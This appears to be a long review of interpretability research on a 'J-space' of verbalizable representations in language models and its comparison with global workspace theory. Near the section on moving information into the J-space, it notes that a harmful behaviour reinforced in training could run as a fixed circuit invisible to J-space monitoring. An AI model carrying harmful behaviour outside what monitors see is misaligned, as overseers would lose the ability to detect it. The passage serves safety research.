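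The researchers ablated only the J-lens vector for the implied concept, "France", in one of two bands of layers. Ablating it between 75% and 92% of the way through the network made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected of layers that prepare the output. Ablating it between 38% and 54% barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Ablating the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

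This is a cleaner comparison than the fourteen tasks, because both questions concern the same concept and need the same kind of one-word answer. The ablation did have an effect, since it disrupted avoidance, but naming survived. The information that leads to "France" must therefore have reached the later layers by another route, perhaps through related J-lens vectors or outside the J-space. The early J-space representation seems to matter when the model has to do something unusual with the concept, in this case avoid it.

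The fivefold increase started from a low base because the researchers kept only the 63 items on which the model normally gave the forbidden answer with a probability of 15% or less. The model may therefore still have avoided the forbidden answer in most cases after the ablation.

### Remembering across a gap

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on trace conditioning. Animals, including people, can learn to associate two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the connection, but if a gap of a second or two separates the stimuli, learning seems to require awareness. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing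 the sequence when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

Unlike an animal, a transformer doesn't need to keep "violin" active across a gap, because attention can retrieve the word from any earlier position. The adjacent case may still be easier because many transformers have induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These are enough to produce "river" straight after "violin", but they don't help when the words after "violin" vary. The model then has to work out that the first word predicts the last. The ablation may have made it harder for the model to discover or use this more abstract rule, whatever the length of the gap. Testing several nonzero gap lengths would show whether distance itself matters.

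### Two formats for one trait

Research that does not use the J-lens has also found restricted access to information. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters in turn, with four sentences implying that a character was, say, patient or ambitious. They then trained linear classifiers on the activation at the end of each sentence to predict the traits of all the characters described up to that point. A routing layer learned which classifier to use for each character.

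One classifier specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. The two read largely unrelated directions, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. So if Alice is tall and the text describes Bob next, the model represents Alice's height in one format on the tokens about her and in another on the tokens about Bob.

The model uses these formats for different purposes. To answer "Who came after Alice?", it can find tokens where the previous character is Alice and read the current character, Bob. The previous-character format also helps it detect when two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. But for questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?" or "What is the tall person's name?", the model relies on the current-character format alone, even though a probe can also read the answer from the previous-character format.

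This restriction could explain why many capable models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggle to say what Bob prepares when given the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks". The wording tends to make a model attach two facts, about two people, to the word "food". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can answer correctly, so newer models may be able to get around the limit.

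Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their results, in which the model can answer questions only about information in the J-space. The parallel is incomplete because Bogdan and Lindsey did not test whether the current-character format lies in the J-space, and because comparing two characters is hardly an automatic task. Bogdan and Lindsey's result does show that a model can hold a fact in a form that only some operations can use, even when all of them seem to require reasoning.

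### What makes a task automatic

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks a model can still do under their interventions as automatic and those it can no longer do as flexible. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined operationally as processing that does not depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

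To avoid this circularity, the researchers need a criterion they can apply before running the ablation. They propose that the model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context specifies. This works well for the language and line-length experiments. Writing the next word of a Spanish text is always much the same operation, while answering a question about the language could require naming an author, a greeting or a currency. But the researchers picked those tasks because the difference was clear, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict which route an arbitrary computation will take.

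Their other results show how hard such predictions are. Picking the odd one out and completing an analogy both involve comparing the meanings of words, but the ablation harms only the second. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, yet ablation badly damages performance on TriviaQA, and swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answer to "the capital of France is", surely one of its most practised facts. The results for recall may conflict partly because a swap tests whether the J-space can influence an answer, while an ablation tests whether the answer needs it. If a model reads the country both from the J-space and from the word "France" in the prompt, its recall could appear automatic under ablation but not under a swap.

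Whether a computation passes through the J-space may also depend on the model. Neel Nanda and his students tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B but did not find the reported pattern for rhymes or mental arithmetic. Nanda thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.

It would be easier to test whether practice makes a computation automatic if researchers controlled the practice. They could train a model heavily on one type of two-step question and check whether its answers gradually stopped depending on the J-space. They would also need to rule out memorisation of the answers, for instance by testing the model on new combinations of facts.

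### Moving information into the J-space

These results count as fragmentation in one respect, because two tasks that need the same fact can draw on different sources for it, much as the parallel pathways for addition compute different parts of a sum. But the separation is incomplete. The character count normally stays outside the J-space, though a question is enough to bring it in, and the model can then report it or use it for an arbitrary task such as finding a first letter. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a neat demonstration of information moving on demand from an automatic to an accessible form.

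Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that moves information from automatic computations into the J-space. The transfer is also limited. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition instead of the pathways it had used. In these experiments, changes in the J-space also did not carry over to the automatic route, since the model kept writing Spanish after the swap to "French".

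The two routes usually agree in normal use because both start from the same text. They can disagree when something changes only one of them. An ordinary instruction can do this, as when the researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript was Python.

Computations that bypass the J-space also limit what monitoring it can reveal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour reinforced often enough in training might become a fixed circuit and, like line wrapping, run without appearing in the J-space.

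## Layers, capacity and wiring of the J-space

Most of the swaps and ablations described so far covered only a band of middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the measurements behind this choice. It also covers how much the J-space holds, how abruptly the network settles on a content, and how strongly other components respond to it. Global workspace theory makes predictions about each of these properties.

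### Where the band begins and ends

The researchers used CKA to compare the patterns of similarity among J-lens vectors at different layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end. The changes between blocks are more gradual in some models, and the researchers note that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

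Four other statistics put the boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the network's depth:

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| How sharply the scores single out a few words | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less again |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | About chance | Most often | Falls towards chance |
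| How many dimensions the J-lens vectors spread over | Few | Most of the stream | Slightly more |

The second statistic, excess kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a bell curve. If 1,000 words have bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, changing one score to 10 raises the excess kurtosis to nearly 8.

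In the middle band, the readout consists of a few concepts that persist from token to token and are mostly not the next word. In the last layers it becomes a prediction of the next token, though the next token sometimes appears in the middle band too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew this second boundary partly after the fact and have no principled definition that separates an intermediate thought from preparation for output.

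The first boundary has a different weakness because all four statistics depend on the J-lens, which may be too crude to read the early layers. They also depend on one another. If the early J-lens vectors occupy only a few dimensions, many words must have similar vectors, and the readout can hardly single out a few of them.

One sign of the boundary comes from the weights alone. At the start of the band, the directions along which MLP neurons write match particular attention heads in the next layer better than random directions do, but this effect soon disappears. Gurnee and colleagues also cite two findings made without the J-lens. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues identified a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, between more redundant early and late layers, and they too connected it to global workspace theory. Two components are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic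 if they together provide information that neither has alone. XOR is an extreme case of synergy, because one input reveals nothing about the output but the two together determine it. Janiak and colleagues gradually changed one input into another and found that middle-layer activations stay nearly constant for a while and then change abruptly, which divides them into stable regions with sharp boundaries.

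Synergy and stable regions occur in similar layers but are different properties. Synergy concerns how components combine information, and stable regions concern how a layer responds to changes in its input. A network could have either without shared concepts, since separate circuits for separate tasks could each combine many inputs or settle firmly on one answer. The two findings make it more likely that something changes in the middle of the network, but they do not show that the J-space is responsible.

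The exact boundaries may also be specific to the models Anthropic studied. Nanda was not convinced of all the structural details and suspected that some have other explanations or do not generalise between models.

### Twenty-five vectors but far fewer ideas

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at a position, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time. They did the same with an equally large set of random directions, and stopped counting when another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than another random direction would. The median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 across the band. With that many vectors, the J-space explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the random directions did.

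An analysis of sparse autoencoder features suggests a similarly small share. The researchers passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and calculated the kurtosis of the resulting scores, which is high when a few words score far above the rest. A feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, near the top 0.1% of all features. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". A feature for the counter in a program's loop had a kurtosis of only 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range had 0.5. When the researchers excluded features that mainly promote the next token, the share that passed their threshold peaked at about 15%.

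A count of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout also contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", which all relate to one topic. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the vocabulary also has several tokens for the same concept, such as "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien".

The researchers used lists of 80 words to better estimate how many ideas the J-space holds at once. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any layer of the band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, no matter how many the model had read. In a single layer, 79% of the way through the network, only one or two were present. The model may therefore hold more words by keeping different ones in different layers.

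With 80 words from a single category, nearly all appeared in the readouts after the model had read only the first few. The readouts can hold this many because the band contains 14 of the 25 sampled layers, which offer up to 350 places. Since the model cannot be remembering words it has not read, it seems to represent the category as a whole, which raises the scores of all its members.

A change of topic clears this content quickly. When a list moved from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category faded within a few words of the next block's start. Within a block, however, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the new topic, rather than the passage of tokens, removes them.

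Dehaene and Naccache initially thought the figure of 25 was high, because most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They suspected that the vectors overlap in meaning and that the J-space might hold something more like a single state of mind. The list results support this suspicion. Butlin and his co-authors warn that the figure could also be too low, because counting with the J-lens leaves out ideas that have no token of their own.

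The list test also did not require the model to keep unrelated words active. Attention can fetch earlier words when they become relevant, so the six words may be what the model keeps by default rather than the most it could hold. A question that required combining eight or ten unrelated items at one position would test the limit more directly.

### Holding a concept while doing arithmetic

In another experiment, the model had to concentrate on two things at once while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. The researchers checked how often words related to both tasks appeared in the top ten at the same token. As a control, they measured the second task in a separate prompt where the model had only that task.

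| Tasks | Second task also present | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as in the control, while a concept and a calculation mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the computed answer at "on". Over the whole response, the answer reached the top five in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only task. The drop was smaller for the concept.

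This is a mild form of the interference that global workspace theory predicts. Dehaene and Naccache see it as a sign of limited capacity, though they are unsure whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. The model never had to state the answer, so the fall from 95% to 72% describes what the lens showed, not how often the model would have calculated correctly. The model could also spread the two tasks over many tokens, and they might interfere more if it had to finish both at a single token.

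### Settling on one of two countries

The theory also predicts ignition, the abrupt entry of a content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous words. They took the starting vectors for two countries, A and B, and put the mixture

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

in the last position of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. In every layer, they measured how far the activation h had moved along the line from the activation for pure B to the one for pure A:

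share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and calculating it does not require the J-lens.

In early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to 0 until α reached a threshold, then switched to nearly 1. For the most ambiguous mixture of each pair, the shares clustered around 0.5 early in the network. About halfway through, the shares within the J-space were mostly near 0 or 1, while many of those outside it were still near 0.5. By the middle of the band, the shares both inside and outside the J-space had split into two groups.

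This is good evidence that the model commits to one country, but weaker evidence of a special point of entry. The range of α over which the share goes from 10% to 90% shrinks steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so much of the sharpening happens before the band begins. The rest of the activation also commits, only slightly later and less sharply than the J-space.

Ordinary layers in sequence could produce this effect. If each layer pushes a share s slightly away from 0.5 by replacing it with 3s² − 2s³, a share of 0.45 becomes 0.43 after one layer, 0.34 after three and 0.02 after seven. The brain uses feedback loops for this amplification, but a stack of layers can do it in a single pass.

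The two groups of shares also arise differently from the brain's two kinds of response at threshold, which occur even when the stimulus is identical. A transformer given the same input computes the same activations each time, apart from small numerical differences. The variation here comes from the sentences, some of which presumably bias the model towards one country. If the switch is steep and its threshold differs from sentence to sentence, two groups will appear without any random process.

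The mixture also tests which of two contents prevails, not whether a weak content enters the J-space at all. Before they saw this experiment, Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a multimodal model an image at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, activity in early layers should grow steadily with contrast, while the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold.

### Other tests of ignition

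Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured abruptness across layers instead. For 12 models, he trained linear probes at every layer to detect mostly grammatical properties, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy at layer ℓ:

accuracy = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

A higher β means the property becomes readable more suddenly. β averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which process text without attention. Rahbar interprets this as support for the idea that attention acts as a global broadcast. Shuffling the labels as a control lowered the average from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index reflects real information in the activations.

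Other predictions failed. β was not consistently higher in larger models or for inputs with fewer masked words, although the theory suggested that a stronger signal would make the transition sharper. Huginn-3.5B, which repeats the same block of layers, was expected to score highest because repetition resembles the brain's feedback loops. But it averaged 111.0 across depth, less than the standard transformers, and reached 234.8 only when Rahbar measured across repetitions.

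The steepness values (β) are hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its range within 4.39/β layers. That is about 0.03 layers for a β of 130 and 0.06 for 68.7, a difference that one measurement per layer cannot detect. 23% of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300. Without those fits, the averages were 77.2 and 36.4. The gap remains, but these values still imply a jump within a fraction of a layer. Yet the accuracy curves for the larger Mamba model, whose β averaged 79, look almost straight, so a few extreme fits may dominate its average.

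Even a reliable index of this kind would not measure ignition as the theory defines it, because β describes how accuracy changes with depth, not how a layer responds to stronger input. The country experiment is more relevant because it varies the input. The choice of properties also matters, because Claude's J-space mostly leaves out grammatical information unless a question requires it. If grammatical properties become readable abruptly too, then abruptness does not distinguish J-space content.

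A study of image-reading models bears on selection more than on thresholds. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) built one Jacobian lens for the part of the model that processes the image and another for the part that processes language. Both lenses produce readouts in the same output vocabulary. When estimating the language lens, they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight so that the more numerous image tokens would not dominate.

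For the same image, the question changed which concepts were readable, such as an object's name or its colour. Intervening on these concepts redirected answers that required multi-step reasoning, and generally worked better when the researchers represented a concept by a set of tokens instead of its name alone. During training to align images with language, concepts became readable early but reliable selection according to the question developed later, so a readable concept is not by itself evidence of a mechanism that selects it.

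Huang and Wang found these functions in models of several families and sizes, but the internal organisation differed, which is another reason not to treat the boundaries at 38% and 92% as general. Researchers can use Huang and Wang's lenses to follow one concept from the image into the language layers, which could also help with the contrast experiment that Dehaene and Naccache proposed.

### How strongly later components respond

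If the J-space is a format for broadcasting, the network's components should respond to it more than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this first for MLP layers. They passed a direction v through the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with the median for random directions r of the same length:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(r)‖.

The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. The gain for the directions along which individual neurons write stayed near 1 throughout. These gains only approximate the network's normal behaviour, because an MLP usually receives many features together and its response to one can depend on the others.

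Many neurons seem to read J-space content soon after it forms, while writing to the J-space seems more common near the output. The researchers sorted sparse autoencoder features into groups by how closely they align with the J-space, took an equal number from each of six groups, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would supply the best match for about 17% of neurons. Early in the band, the most aligned group supplied the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned for 6%. For output weights, the same pattern was strongest late in the band.

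For each attention head, the researchers combined the value and output matrices into a single matrix W, which converts what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. They looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and preserve their identity, meaning that for a J-lens vector v, Wv is closer to v than to the other J-lens vectors. A head with both properties would pass on "France" as "France" rather than as "Belgium". The researchers selected the top 1% of heads in the band and called them broadcast heads. Most of these heads are in the first half of the band.

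They then ablated these heads and compared the effect with ablating an equal number of random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Normal | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 readout words that remain, in the most affected layers | 100% | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that change | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected thought | 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above normal |

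Ablating the broadcast heads makes the model worse at reporting injected thoughts but leaves most ordinary prediction intact. The drop in reporting is unsurprising, because the injected thoughts were J-lens vectors and the researchers had selected the heads for their ability to copy such vectors. Ablating the same heads while the model answers two-step questions would show whether they also carry concepts that the model produces by itself.

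Two-thirds of the top words also remained in the most affected layers. Other heads may carry them, or the layers at each position may recompute them. Butlin and his co-authors consider the evidence from the heads inconclusive because the scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, so each head might transmit only part of the J-space, or transmit it imperfectly.

### The selection objection

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also raise a more basic objection. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the output, so it should also tend to find directions with large effects inside the network. Each direction could have those effects in a different way, so their influence isn't evidence that they share a common format.

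A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the stream holds two numbers. The next MLP takes only the first number as input and adds three times its value back to it, and a word's score is the sum of the two resulting numbers. Raising the first number by 1 raises the score by 4, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1, so the word's J-lens vector is (4, 1). Scaled to length one, this vector produces an MLP output of 3 × 4/√17, or about 2.9. The median for random directions is about 2.1, and the word's unembedding direction, (1, 1), also gives about 2.1. The J-lens vector has a higher gain because its calculation already includes the MLP.

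Some of the measured gain probably has this origin, but it is less clear that all of it does. The J-lens derives its vectors the same way in every layer, yet the gain is close to 1 in the first third of the network. To explain this, the objection needs a further assumption, such as that the early J-lens vectors are mostly noise.

Gurnee and colleagues made two comparisons that bear on the question. In one, they repeated the search for broadcast heads after randomly rotating the whole set of J-lens vectors. Rotation preserves every length and angle, so this tests whether any set of vectors with the same arrangement would have such heads. The heads selected for the rotated vectors copied them much less well than the broadcast heads copied the real ones, which rules out an explanation based on geometry alone. The comparison does not answer the selection objection, because that objection concerns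 the vectors' effect on the output, which rotation removes.

Sparse autoencoder features are a better comparison because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to influence the output. The features most aligned with the J-space had the highest MLP gain, while the less aligned half had about the same gain as random directions. Early in the band, the most aligned 1% had higher gain than the J-lens vectors. If the high gain came only from how the J-lens chooses directions, features that merely resemble J-lens vectors should have lower gain than the vectors themselves. The researchers suggest that these features are closer to the directions the model uses, because a feature does not have to correspond to a single token.

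The control is still not fully independent, because the researchers used the J-lens to decide which features count as aligned. Any feature that strongly promotes a few words ends up in the top group, even if it only prepares the next token. A stricter comparison would use directions that affect the output as much as J-lens vectors do but don't promote any small group of words. If MLP layers and attention heads responded to these directions just as strongly, influence on the output would be enough to explain the wiring results. A much weaker response would suggest that the network responds more strongly to concepts it can put into words.

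## Whether the accessible representations form one system

Words such as "France", "spider" and "repeat" can all appear in the J-space, and changing them changes Claude's answers. They might belong to one system, with common rules for what enters it and where its contents go, or each might have become accessible in its own way and have little in common with the others except that the J-lens can find it. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims about this, each stronger than the last.

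The weakest claim is that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report, hold in mind when told to, and use in flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a privileged stream, unified by something such as shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and carry its contents to other parts of the network. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it. Such a workspace would connect modules that each do sophisticated work, send the same information to all of them, and let its current contents influence what enters next.

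Researchers can show that a set exists by intervening on one concept at a time. To show that a stream exists, they have to study how concepts affect one another and whether those concepts depend on the same components. To show that a workspace exists, they must also find the modules. Butlin and his colleagues think the evidence for a set is strong. They see signs of a stream but are not convinced that it exists. They accept "global workspace" as a name for what Anthropic found, though they think it differs from the workspace of the traditional theory.

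### Evidence for a privileged set

The swaps changed both Claude's reports and its reasoning, and instructions changed what the J-space contained, which suggests that the accessible representations form one set. One weakness is that Gurnee and colleagues mostly tested different properties on different concepts, and some concepts, such as number words, failed the test of reuse. Running every test on the same few hundred concepts would show how many have all the properties.

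The neuroscientist Erik Hoel raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026). The J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model will say, so it measures how reportable a representation is. Hoel argues that a theory of consciousness built on reportability cannot fail, because its predictions and the reports that test them come from the same source. He also interprets the other results more modestly. For example, "broadcast" may only mean that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information.

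This objection is strong against treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness. It is weaker against the claim of a privileged set, because the definition of a J-lens vector does not determine the results of the experiments. A direction that promotes the word "spider" might not have affected the number of legs in the answer. A model can report something that plays no part in its reasoning, which answers Hoel's question of how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reports a method of addition that it does not use. A network could also keep separate copies of each concept for reports and for reasoning, and then the swaps would have changed only the reports.

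One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective commented that the workspace theory adds no predictions, because any network has to store and reuse intermediate results to chain steps efficiently. Nanda already suspected, for a similar reason, that models have what he calls a "cognitive space". A network that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to keep the 7 somewhere that later layers can read. The paper convinced him that this space exists and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace, which he considers the paper's least interesting claim.

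Some tests based on the theory had results that do not follow from efficiency alone, such as the one in which Claude had to avoid the obvious answer. Nanda grants that the hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after the results.

The J-space is also only an approximation of whatever set of representations the model uses, which Butlin and his co-authors call the W-space. An approximation is enough to show that some representations are accessible. It gives weaker support to the claim that all accessible representations share a mechanism, because researchers would first need to know which ones are accessible.

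### Tests in other models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They estimated the J-lens from 25 short texts and wrote new questions to suit the model's abilities.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
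| Comparing J-lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks, but less clean, and four or five instead of three |
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Reproduced |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning rhymes and mental arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the successful tests are better evidence that the model has a set of accessible concepts than that one concept leads to the next. Reporting a concept or holding it in mind shows only that the concept is accessible. Two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic require one J-space content to lead to another, and those tests either failed or have another explanation. "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related in Qwen that swapping one partly swaps the other.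 Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy. The missing results might appear with harder questions and, for rhymes and arithmetic, a stronger open model.

Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"). The same group found that the J-lens showed tokens of this kind after ambiguous text. For example, they appeared when a line break suggested that "the drummer boy marched in line" might be verse, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Subtracting the tokens' vectors made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. It normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, but after the subtraction it listed the health benefits of eggs.

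If this result holds up, the J-space contains requests for operations as well as the results of operations, which a system that coordinates other processes would need. The evidence is still preliminary. Ablating the vectors without subtracting an additional amount had little effect, and Nanda notes that the tokens may only indicate that the model is confused.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words across 23 open language models. In late layers, models from different families had an average CKA of 0.78. Much of this agreement comes from how the models arrange their output words, since the unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64. Close agreement would not establish a stream, because two models could arrange their vectors the same way while each used separate mechanisms for numbers and for verse.

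Hoel cites an analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect in which the J-lens vectors of open models do not fall into three sharp blocks of layers. He argues that a workspace needs contents that stay comparable from one layer to the next. He adds that if models without such blocks can do much the same things as Claude, then the blocks are a poor guide to consciousness. He doesn't rely heavily on the analysis because it is someone else's, and notes that it is not an exact replication.

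A stream probably does not need sharp blocks. Its format could change gradually with depth, as long as later layers keep rewriting the contents in the new format. But gradual change would make it harder to say where the stream begins and ends, and would weaken the comparison with a distinct workspace.

### Signs of a common stream

A unified stream should have limits that apply to all its contents. Claude's J-space holds only a few topics at once, which is some evidence of such limits. The contents should also affect one another. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, changing the intermediate result 21 changes what comes later, so one content influences the next. Butlin and his co-authors point out that this is weaker than holistic influence, in which everything currently in the stream would help determine what enters it. Finally, the contents should share mechanisms. The broadcast heads are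 a candidate, but each may carry only part of the J-space.

Butlin and his co-authors illustrate the alternative to a single system with a hypothetical model in which some representations are accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing. The two kinds have little influence on each other and affect reasoning in somewhat different ways. The J-lens would find both, since both make the model more likely to say certain words, and both would pass tests of reporting and reasoning. The researchers don't consider this a realistic possibility, but experiments on one kind of content at a time could not rule it out.

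Two of Anthropic's results count against the view that the accessible representations belong to entirely unconnected mechanisms. When Claude had to give the first letter of the word for a line's length, changing the number in the J-space changed the letter from F to S, so a number can reach a process that deals with spelling. When Claude represented fruit while doing a calculation, the two contents mostly appeared at different tokens, which would not be expected if the mechanisms were unconnected. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted words in the top ten of the readout, where one word can push another off the list even if the two don't compete inside the network.

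### Networks with a built-in workspace

Researchers can more easily study how modules share information when they have built the channel themselves. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues gave a group of neural modules a shared workspace made of slots, and in 2025 Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained a network to chain operations by routing information through a workspace. Such workspaces can improve coordination and generalisation. However, He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that the usual tests, performance and ablation, show only that a workspace helps, not what the modules do with its contents.

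AFGW, a small language model trained by He and Wu, has modules that can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The model needs both to answer "Where is the football?" In each of four rounds, the modules' messages compete and the workspace broadcasts a weighted mixture of them to every module.

The model could reach a correct answer in two ways. In what He and Wu call recombination, the holder module sends "Jeff" and the location module then looks up where Jeff is. In relay, their term for the other way, the message already contains the final answer and the location module only passes it on. The model fails in both cases if the channel stops working.

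To tell them apart, He and Wu transplant a message from a different story. In the original story, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other, Bill is in the kitchen with the football.

| What the location module does with the transplanted message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the other story's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

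If Bill were in the hospital in both stories, relay and recombination would produce the same answer, so the transplant could not distinguish them. Many ordinary swaps have this problem.

The four main AFGW models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. The message worked by changing what the location module looked up. Restoring the module's original memory queries while leaving the transplanted message in place brought back the original output in all but one case. In a version with three receiving modules, a single message led all three to give their own recombined answers in 84% of trials, which is good evidence of broadcasting.

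A built-in workspace does not guarantee this result. He and Wu also trained two models in which one module could read every record and the output could draw directly on the workspace. Both models answered every test question correctly. When they removed the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, and transplanting another story's broadcast changed no answers. The module had learned to carry out both steps by itself, so a trained network can leave its broadcast channel nearly unused.

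Training data can also determine what a channel does. Two other models had the same design, and accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap did not distinguish them. In the three-answer test, one relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. The model that relayed had been trained on stories in which the location module's own records were random, so it had learned not to rely on them.

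Ablation can also make a channel look less important than it is. In two models with a second route between the modules, removing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, but transplants changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer. The models used the workspace even though they could mostly do without it. Claude may likewise use the J-space for some tasks it can still do after J-space ablation.

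The swap of "spider" for "ant" is already much like this test, because the researchers supply only the animal and the model has to supply the number of legs. Relay is still possible in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the vector for "France" may carry part of "Paris" with it. He and Wu tried their method on a smaller Qwen model that writes a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They did not test the J-space, but they call workspace-like representations in large models the natural next target.

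### An experiment with sums and rhymes

The three-answer test could be adapted to look for separate arithmetic and writing mechanisms. Suppose a researcher tells a model to add 4 and 5 silently, then write a line of verse that rhymes with the result. The model might end the line with "shine". In a second run, the model adds 2 and 6 and doubles the result, so its answer is "sixteen". The researcher replaces the representation of "nine" in the first run with the representation of "eight" from the second, after the model has computed the sum but before it has chosen a rhyme. If the replacement has no effect, the line still ends with "shine". If it carries over the second run's answer, the line ends with "sixteen". If the writing process uses the new number, the line ends with a word that rhymes with "eight", such as "gate".

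A word like "gate" would show that a number can pass from arithmetic to writing, but not that the two kinds of content share mechanisms. For that, the researcher could find the attention heads that carry intermediate numbers in ordinary sums and, separately, the heads that carry planned rhymes in ordinary verse. Ablating each group and testing both tasks would give a clear contrast:

| Intervention | One stream | Independent mechanisms |
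|---|---|---|
| Replace "nine" with "eight" | The line rhymes with "eight" | The line still rhymes with "nine" |
| Ablate the heads that carry numbers | Sums and rhymes both suffer | Only sums suffer |
| Ablate the heads that carry rhymes | Sums and rhymes both suffer | Only rhymes suffer |
| Add a calculation while the model plans a rhyme | The planned rhyme weakens | The planned rhyme is unaffected |

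The experiment needs several controls. Some heads are necessary for almost everything, so the researcher should also test a task that bypasses the J-space, such as line wrapping. If performance on line wrapping gets worse by as much as performance on sums and rhymes, the heads support processing in general. Two samples of arithmetic prompts may also produce different lists of heads, so the lists for arithmetic and verse must differ by more than the two arithmetic lists do. For the last row, the researcher should measure the strength of the planned rhyme directly instead of its rank in the readout.

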